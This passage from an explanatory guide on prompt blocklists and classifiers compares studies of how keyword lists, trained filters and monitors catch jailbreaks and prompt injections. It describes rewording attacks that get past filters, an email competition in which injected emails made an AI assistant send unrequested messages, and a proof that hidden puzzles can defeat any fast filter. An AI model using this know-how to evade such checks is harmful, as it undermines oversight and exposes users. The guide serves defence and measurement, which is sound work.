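Maiorano treats the drop as a lower bound because one model wrote all the paraphrases, and a determined person might do better. But Maiorano checked only 15 of the 300 paraphrases by hand to see whether they had kept their purpose. If some of the others had become harmless, the list was right to pass them, and the true drop is smaller. The model was also told to avoid trigger words, so the test measures deliberate avoidance. People who reword a request innocently will often keep the usual words.

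Maiorano tested the list mostly with stubs as targets and also used it to screen prompts to Gemini. The block rates were identical, but this is only weak evidence that Gemini's own training stopped nothing that the list had missed. The test counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained one particular phrase, or if the server returned an error code for a forbidden or too-frequent request. If Gemini refused in other words, the test counted the attack as unblocked. Maiorano had already corrected an earlier version that looked for "I'm sorry", which one of the stubs included in its ordinary replies.

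Maiorano also tested limits on request rates, answer length and the choice of model, and reports that they resist rewording. These controls do not depend on wording, but when requests arrived slowly enough to stay under the rate limit, the controls blocked none of the 60 originals, so paraphrasing could not reduce the number blocked.

### Nine patterns on two models

Niloy and Rahaman tested a similar list in front of two real models. It had nine regular expressions for role-play personas, attempts to override instructions and signs of encoded text. They sent each model 20 attack prompts, with and without the list, and counted how often the attacks succeeded.

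| Model | Successes without the list | Successes with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 10 of 20 (50%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9 of 20 (45%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |

The list blocked none of ten harmless prompts, which is too few to show that false alarms are rare.

The two studies measured different things, so this much better figure can't be compared directly with Maiorano's 10%. Niloy and Rahaman chose their 20 prompts from two families of attack, role-play and disguised text, and the list had patterns for both. They didn't reword the prompts to avoid the patterns, so the results show how well the list covers familiar kinds of attack but don't show how well it works after rewording. Even so, at least a quarter of the attacks on each model succeeded with the list in place.

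A success rate also depends on the model. If the list blocks a prompt that the model would have refused anyway, the success rate stays the same. The list may therefore have blocked more than the three or four prompts by which the columns differ.

Niloy and Rahaman call these results provisional. They scored the answers with the program that misread curly apostrophes, which was especially unreliable for Llama-3.1-8B. They also ran each prompt only once, although the answers varied randomly, so differences of three and four prompts could easily change in a second run. A reminder to refuse harmful requests, added to the models' instructions, did better than the list, with only two successes on Mistral-7B and one on Llama-3.1-8B. The same doubts apply to those numbers, and nobody measured how many harmless requests the reminder caused the models to refuse.

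### The same prompts against trained filters

A list that misses reworded prompts may still be better than the alternatives. Zhang and colleagues put several filters on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator from 2022, and ran their collection of risky prompts through each. They generated two pictures per prompt and counted the prompt as a failure if a detector found the intended risk in either one.

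| Filter | What it checks | Prompts that still produced a risky picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 79.0% |
| Keyword list | Prompt | 11.9% |
| Trained text filter | Prompt | 24.7% |
| Q16, a trained image filter | Picture | 51.0% |
| Another trained image filter, best at pornography | Picture | 66.2% |
| All four together | Both | 8.9% |

All the figures are averages over the 14 categories. Zhang and colleagues give an average of 17.0% for the trained text filter, but their results for the individual categories average 24.7%. The published figure matches the result for the last category, so it may be a copying error. The keyword list comes first with either figure.

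Part of the list's lead comes from logos and cartoon characters, which none of the trained filters had learned to find. Without those two categories and political figures, the gap narrows to 13.0% for the list against 17.6% for the text filter. The list also benefited from entries taken from the test prompts. The researchers give no false alarm rate, which matters because the list includes words like "store" and "Anna" that could appear in harmless prompts.

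The results for political figures seem inconsistent. The list caught 99.8% of these prompts in the earlier test, but 17.8% of them still produced a risky picture in this one, and a blocked prompt can't produce a picture. The two tests may have used different versions of the list or different rules for a match. Either way, small differences between the scores don't deserve much weight.

Zhang and colleagues then applied five automatic rewording methods to a sample of 700 prompts, 50 from each category.

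| Filter | Risky pictures before rewording | Range after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 2% | 10–64% |
| Trained text filter | 19% | 23–52% |
| All four filters together | 0% | 3–25% |

The list's starting figure is lower than in the previous table because this sample is different and smaller. The list's worst result was much worse than the text filter's and came from a method that raised the text filter's failures by only four percentage points. With the other four methods, fewer risky pictures got past the list than past the text filter. A rewording counts only if the picture still shows the original risk, so one that avoids every listed word but loses the meaning is not counted.

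Newer trained filters also depend on wording. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses (2026)* reports that Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 15% of requests in their mildest wording and 94% in their bluntest, though the intent was the same.

### The case for keeping a list

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, a technical director there, wrote that developers should be wary of filters that look for known bad content, because there are "infinite ways to rephrase" an attack. David C recommends limiting what an AI system can do if an attack succeeds. For example, a model that reads emails from strangers shouldn't have access to privileged tools.

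David C's warning is about prompt injection, not secrets or swearing, and he doesn't call lists useless. He also points out that attackers will probably have to refine their attempts, so failed requests can give early warning. A match with a well-known attack phrase could do the same, even though the list won't stop the attacker's next attempt.

People who run filters can reply that many of the prompts they want to stop come from careless colleagues, who aren't rewording anything. *Sentra-Guard (2025)*, which presents a rival defence, describes keyword filters as vulnerable to paraphrasing but computationally efficient. Lists are also quick to change. An administrator on Azure can add a new attack phrase and have it working about five minutes later, without retraining a model.

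The studies support part of this reply. Maiorano's list stopped every jailbreak in the fixed set, and Zhang and colleagues' list caught nearly all the names, so a list can be very good at finding strings its writers already know. None of the experiments tested access keys or product code names, or measured how many careless leaks a list prevents. The case for using a list for such strings depends mainly on a key having no synonyms.

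Fast updates help less than they seem to, because an administrator can add a phrase only after someone notices it, and a filter's log doesn't record misses. Maiorano could write 54 more patterns and block all 60 originals, but that wouldn't show how many new paraphrases the longer list would catch. Updates work best when many people copy the same text, such as an attack that spreads on a forum.

Keyword lists seem to work much less well for themes and intentions. Midjourney's list had obvious gaps even when users weren't trying to avoid it, and Maiorano's list missed most attacks of the types it was meant to stop. A company that relies on keywords alone to screen for a subject such as violence will probably miss many harmful prompts, though these studies are too small to show how many.

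Tarnwell can get a better estimate for its own list by taking 30 prompts that deserve a flag and asking colleagues who haven't seen the list to write each request in their own words. If the list catches 27 of the originals and 9 of the new versions, rewording has cut its recall from 90% to 30%. The colleagues shouldn't try to beat the filter, because the aim is to measure ordinary variation in wording. Tarnwell can then use the misses to improve the list, but it needs new prompts for the next test, because a list will do well on the prompts that supplied its entries.

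## Combining the list with checks that read meaning

A classifier may flag a prompt as harmful even if it contains no listed word, so many platforms run both checks. They then have to decide what to do when only one check flags a prompt.

### Blocking on both flags or on either

Take the public chatbot that receives a million prompts a day, 1,000 of them harmful. Its list has a recall of 60% and a false alarm rate of 1%. Suppose the company adds a classifier with a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 2%.

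| Arrangement | Recall | False alarm rate | Harmful prompts caught | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List alone | 60% | 1% | 600 | 9,990 | 5.7% |
| Classifier alone | 90% | 2% | 900 | 19,980 | 4.3% |
| Block if both flag | 54% | 0.02% | 540 | 200 | 73% |
| Block if either flags | 96% | 2.98% | 960 | 29,770 | 3.1% |

The last two rows are based on the assumption that the checks make their mistakes independently, so their rates can be multiplied. Both checks flag 60% × 90% = 54% of the harmful prompts and 1% × 2% = 0.02% of the harmless ones. When a flag from either check is enough, a prompt passes only if neither check flags it, which happens for 40% × 10% = 4% of the harmful prompts and 99% × 98% = 97.02% of the harmless ones.

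Requiring both the list and the classifier to flag a prompt removes nearly all the false alarms but misses 360 harmful prompts that the classifier alone would have caught. This rule suits actions that hurt people when taken by mistake, such as suspending an account. Blocking a prompt when either one flags it catches 60 more harmful prompts than the classifier alone but adds 9,790 false alarms, about 163 for each extra catch, which few harms are serious enough to justify.

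The company can also set the blocking rule separately for each entry. A match with the access-key pattern could block a prompt by itself, while a match with "kill" could block a prompt only if the classifier also flags it.

### When both checks make the same mistake

If the list and the classifier miss prompts independently, a harmful prompt that the list has missed is no more likely than any other harmful prompt to get past the classifier. Rewording a prompt in milder language breaks this assumption, because the prompt then contains fewer listed words, and classifiers such as Llama Guard 3 also flag mildly worded requests less often.

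Suppose half of the 1,000 harmful prompts are blunt and half are mild, and the checks are independent within each half.

| | Blunt prompts | Mild prompts | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught by the list | 96% | 24% | 60% |
| Caught by the classifier | 99% | 81% | 90% |
| Caught by at least one | 99.96% | 85.6% | 92.8% |

Each check has the same overall recall as before, but together they miss 72 harmful prompts instead of 40. If people learn to word all their requests mildly, the combined recall drops to 85.6%.

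Shared false alarms harm the stricter arrangement even more. "My ex keeps threatening to kill me" could easily set off both checks. If the classifier also flags 10% of the list's false alarms, rather than 2%, the company gets 999 false alarms a day instead of 200, and precision falls from 73% to 35%.

Some measurements of this overlap come from a public competition described in *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025). The 839 participants wrote emails meant to trick an AI email assistant into sending a message that its user hadn't asked for. The organisers then ran several detectors on 25,323 first-round emails that had made the assistant try to send such a message. One detector was a text classifier from Microsoft. Another, TaskTracker, examines a language model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) before and after it reads an email. The organisers ran TaskTracker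 with two related Microsoft models, Phi-3 and Phi-4.

| Pair of detectors | Attacks both would miss if independent | Attacks both missed |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier and TaskTracker with Phi-3 | 9.5% | 11.0% |
| Text classifier and TaskTracker with Phi-4 | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-3 and with Phi-4 | 2.8% | 7.3% |

The first pair's misses were nearly independent. More than twice as many attacks got past both versions of TaskTracker as would have if their misses were independent, so a second check is more useful if it works differently from the first.

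False alarms also add up more slowly when detectors flag some of the same emails. On 1,000 ordinary business emails, the four detectors tested had false alarm rates of 0%, 4%, 5% and 5.7%. If their false alarms were independent, blocking every email that any detector flagged would give a combined rate of 14%, but the measured rate was 10%. Abdelnabi and colleagues consider that too high for a working service. The organisers may have used different thresholds for this test, so the 10% can't reliably be paired with the miss rates in the table.

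### Comparing meanings instead of letters

An encoder can make a list less dependent on exact wording. It is a program that turns each text into a vector, which is a row of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. The filter stores a vector for each listed concept and flags any prompt whose vector is close enough to one of them.

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the concept "new coffee machine" has the vector (4, 3), and a prompt about "the espresso maker we release in April" has (3, 4). The usual measure of closeness, cosine similarity, multiplies the numbers pair by pair, adds the results and divides by the lengths of both vectors:

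(4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 24 / 25 = 0.96

The maximum score is 1. A prompt about restarting a router, with the vector (−3, 4), scores 0. With a threshold of 0.8, the filter flags the prompt about the espresso maker and passes the one about the router, though neither prompt shares a word with the entry.

An ordinary encoder works poorly for this because a prompt's other words also affect its vector. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) adds a small trained layer to an image generator's encoder. For each concept, the layer gives more weight to the related words in the prompt. To provide training examples, a language model wrote a prompt for each concept, such as "a man gets murdered" for "murder", and then a harmless version, "a man gets kissed". Training moved the first prompt's vector towards the concept and the second one's away from it.

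They then tested the filter on prompts that used the listed words and on versions with synonyms. About half of the test prompts were safe, so a filter that passed everything would score about 50%.

| Filter | Accuracy with listed words | Accuracy with synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Substring list | 80.5% | 54.9% |
| General language model, without a list | 74.7% | 76.4% |
| Latent Guard | 86.8% | 82.8% |

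When prompts used synonyms instead of the listed words, the substring list did little better than passing every prompt. But on 145 concepts that weren't in Latent Guard's training, the list was slightly more accurate than Latent Guard when prompts used the listed words (89.5% against 86.7%).

Latent Guard took about one millisecond to compare a prompt with 578 concepts, while the language model took 383 milliseconds. An operator can add a concept without retraining anything, but coverage still depends on which concepts are on the list. When Liu and colleagues removed half the concepts, accuracy on prompts from another collection fell from 79.4% to 60.0%.

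If Tarnwell used this method, an entry for "new coffee machine" would catch prompts from the colleague who avoids writing "Juniper", but it would probably also flag many prompts about the six coffee machines already in the shops.

### A blocklist with an error guarantee

Choosing the threshold is hard because some sentences have many close neighbours and others have few. For the competition's second round, Abdelnabi and colleagues devised a blocklist that gives each listed sentence its own threshold. They call it a Conformal Blocklist, after conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting error limits.

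A language model, here GPT-4o mini, first writes several paraphrases of each blocked sentence. The program measures how far each paraphrase is from the original and uses those distances to set the threshold. With 19 paraphrases, an operator who accepts a 10% miss rate would set the threshold at the 18th-shortest distance. If the same model then writes a 20th paraphrase, its distance is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20. It is missed only if it ranks in the last two places, a chance of 2 in 20. The organisers chose the most cautious setting, the longest distance, which would reduce the chance to 1 in 20 in this example.

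The guarantee covers only paraphrases from the model that wrote the calibration set. A person may reword a sentence in ways GPT-4o mini wouldn't, and Abdelnabi and colleagues state that the guarantee doesn't hold against attackers who adapt. The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms, because the program doesn't use harmless sentences when it chooses a threshold. GPT-4o mini couldn't paraphrase some sentences, and those received a common threshold based on the others.

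No team beat the full set of defences protecting GPT-4o mini in the second round, but nobody knows how much the blocklist helped because the organisers had also changed the classifiers, the instructions and the clean-up of special tokens. Their blocklist used an OpenAI encoder. Tarnwell would need an encoder on its own network, because using OpenAI's would mean sending every prompt to OpenAI before it had been screened.

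### Two classifier services

AWS sells classifiers in two tiers. According to AWS's *Tailor responsible AI with new safeguard tiers in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), the newer Standard tier supports more than 60 languages, compared with three for the Classic tier, and handles typing errors better. In the company's own tests on the 14 most common languages, the Standard tier had a recall of over 78% and a balanced accuracy of over 88%.

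Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless prompts that pass. If recall is 78% and balanced accuracy is 88%, then about 98% of harmless prompts pass and about 2% trigger false alarms. On the chatbot's traffic, that would mean about 20,000 false alarms a day. The real number could be much lower if the test contained many difficult harmless prompts, as a good test would.

The Standard tier adds a few milliseconds to each check and may process prompts outside the customer's AWS region. Tech Jack Solutions' *What Is Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives a price of $0.15 per 1,000 text units, AWS's billing unit for text. A million prompts of one unit each would cost $150.

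Anthropic built its classifiers for the much narrower purpose of stopping its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original design, which used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written description of what to allow and forbid.

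The newer version uses a single system to read the prompt and answer together, so it isn't purely an input filter. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four designs. Testers tried to make the protected model answer eight dangerous questions, and a weakness counted as serious if it produced detailed answers to more than five of them.

| Design | Relative computing cost | Share of real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found |
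|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for both | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The final design needs little extra computation because its first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to activations that the protected model already computes. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, a classifier based on a small Claude model, and the system then combines the two scores. As in the email competition, different kinds of checks complemented each other. The probe's scores were less similar to the classifier's than two classifiers' scores were to each other.

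A keyword list would be a poor replacement for the probe. The second stage checks only what the first stage flags, so a list with 60% recall would limit the whole system to at most 60% recall.

A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million prompts. That includes any justified refusals, so the false alarm rate can be at most about 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues compare this refusal rate with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its original system. Their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so much of the improvement didn't come from the new architecture. The evidence for better protection is also weaker than the rates suggest. If the final design were no stronger than the first, testers would find an average of 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time.

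### What mathematics rules out

No separate filter can be reliable for every possible model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove this for filters on prompts under a few assumptions:

- The model is powerful, and its user doesn't trust it.
- The filter's builders can test the model with any prompts they like but can't see inside it.
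- The filter runs much faster than the model. (A company with an equally powerful filter could use that instead of the model.)
- There are a great many different harmless prompts, and the filter has to let nearly all of them through.

Under these conditions, some models have harmful prompts that no such filter can tell from harmless ones. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic method from 1996 that hides a message quickly but requires a long calculation to reveal it. The model has time to open the puzzle and follow the instruction inside, but a filter that must decide in 50 milliseconds can't open a puzzle that takes two seconds. Like most of cryptography, the proof assumes that nobody will find a shortcut for the calculation.

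Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters on answers, even filters that run longer than the model. The result applies when the harm in an answer is hard to recognise, such as in a long business plan that subtly excludes certain customers.

Such models exist by the first theorem, though the researchers accept that the one they constructed may be contrived. They argue that flaws in cryptography have often looked contrived until somebody used them, and cite a theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. That is a good reason not to rely on a filter to control a model that might be working against its user.

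The theorem doesn't set a miss rate for ordinary deployments, so a filter could still catch 96% of the harmful prompts a chatbot actually receives. The theorem for prompts also doesn't cover filters that can read the model's internals, as Anthropic's probe does. Tarnwell's access-key pattern has a much easier task than the filters in the proof, because it only has to find a string in the text, regardless of what the model would do with it.

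### Controls that ignore the wording

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that many defences that did well against a fixed set of attacks failed after small changes to those attacks. The Google DeepMind team recommends safeguards at every layer of a system, some of which can work without reading the prompt.

**Rate limits** cap how many requests a user can make in a given time. They matter most when someone needs many attempts to find a wording that works. In the first round of the email competition, teams that eventually succeeded first made an average of 89 submissions against the text classifier and 506 against a language model instructed to look for attacks. At 20 submissions a day, those would take about four and a half days and 25 days, respectively. The number varied greatly between teams, so some would have needed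 far less time, and an attacker may open several accounts. A limit also doesn't stop a harmful request that works the first time, and Maiorano's attacks went unblocked when they arrived slowly enough.

**Spending caps** limit how much a flood of requests can cost. Suppose Tarnwell's warranty chatbot normally costs $10 a day and shuts off when it reaches $50. An outsider can't run up a bill of thousands of dollars, but can use up the $50 early in the day and leave customers without a chatbot. A smaller cap for each user, alongside the total, makes that harder.

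**Tool permissions** limit what a successful attack can do. The competition's assistant was supposed to summarise emails or answer questions about them, but it could also send emails, and every successful attack used that ability. Without the sending tool, the hidden instructions could at worst have spoiled the answer. If an assistant needs to send email, the software can restrict it to approved addresses or ask the user to confirm each message. These checks must run outside the model, because an attack that manipulates the model could also make it skip them.

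None of these three controls would keep "Juniper" from a model provider, because a single permitted prompt is enough to reveal it. To keep the name from providers, Tarnwell could run a model on its own network and use it for all work on unreleased products.

### A choice for each of the five entries

| Entry | Choice | Reason and arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| "Juniper" | List plus classifier | The list blocks the name, and a check that reads meaning warns about descriptions of the machine |
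| Access-key pattern | List alone | A key has no synonyms, and replacing keys often limits the damage from a miss |
| Payment-card pattern | List alone | The Luhn check already removes most false alarms |
| Control token | Another control | The tokenizer treats the marker as ordinary text, and the list entry is a backup |
| "damn" | List plus classifier | A person reviews the prompt only if a classifier for abuse also flags it |

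Two entries need a classifier as well as the list. For "Juniper", a flag from either the list or the classifier is enough to trigger a response, because a leak is harmful and an employee can dismiss a needless warning in a few seconds. For "damn", both must flag the prompt, since swearing at a printer doesn't need anyone's attention.

Tarnwell can't buy a ready-made check for "Juniper". Bedrock lets customers describe a forbidden topic, in up to 1,000 characters on the Standard tier according to AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*, but the description would reveal the secret, and the prompts would reach AWS before the check ran. Tarnwell should run a small classifier or encoder on its own network and at first only log its flags. If it wrongly flagged 3% of the 1,000 prompts a week, staff would see about 30 needless warnings, which may be too many.

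### From a miss to a tested entry

A classifier's log reveals some of the list's misses, because it includes the prompts that the classifier rightly flagged and the list passed. Reviewers can also use the two logs to estimate how many harmful prompts got past both checks, with a method that biologists use to count fish. If the list rightly flagged 600 prompts, the classifier 900, and both flagged 540 of the same ones, the estimated total is:

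600 × 900 / 540 = 1,000

The two checks caught 960 prompts between them, so about 40 got past both. This estimate again assumes that the checks are independent. In the example with blunt and mild prompts, the two checks would have about 572 flagged prompts in common, and the formula would give a total of 943. That implies both checks missed only about 16 prompts, when they really missed 72, so the estimate is better treated as a minimum.

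Tarnwell could then work through its misses once a month:

1. **Collect them.** Reviewers take the classifier's correct flags, reports from staff and a random sample of prompts that passed both checks.
2. **Look for a fixed string.** If the misses share a name, a code or a format, it can become an entry. If they share only a meaning, they belong in the classifier's training or test examples.
3. **Test and release it like any other entry.** It needs a full record with an expiry date, a trial without blocking and a staged release. For the trial on Bedrock, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces new capabilities to safely build generative AI applications* (2025) describes a detect mode that previews a filter's results.
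4. **Renew or delete it.** When the expiry date arrives, the owner looks at what the entry caught that no other check did.

An entry that rarely matches may still be useful. The access-key pattern, for example, may be worth keeping even if it goes a year without a match. There is less reason to keep a phrase from last year's popular attack if it has matched nothing for months.

The classifier needs maintenance, just as the list does. A new version can change which prompts it flags even if nobody at Tarnwell edits a setting, so the stored test prompts should go through both checks after every update. Some changes affect both checks. When the coffee machine goes on sale, the product manager has to retire the "Juniper" entry and the check for descriptions of the machine, or staff will keep getting warnings about a product anyone can buy.
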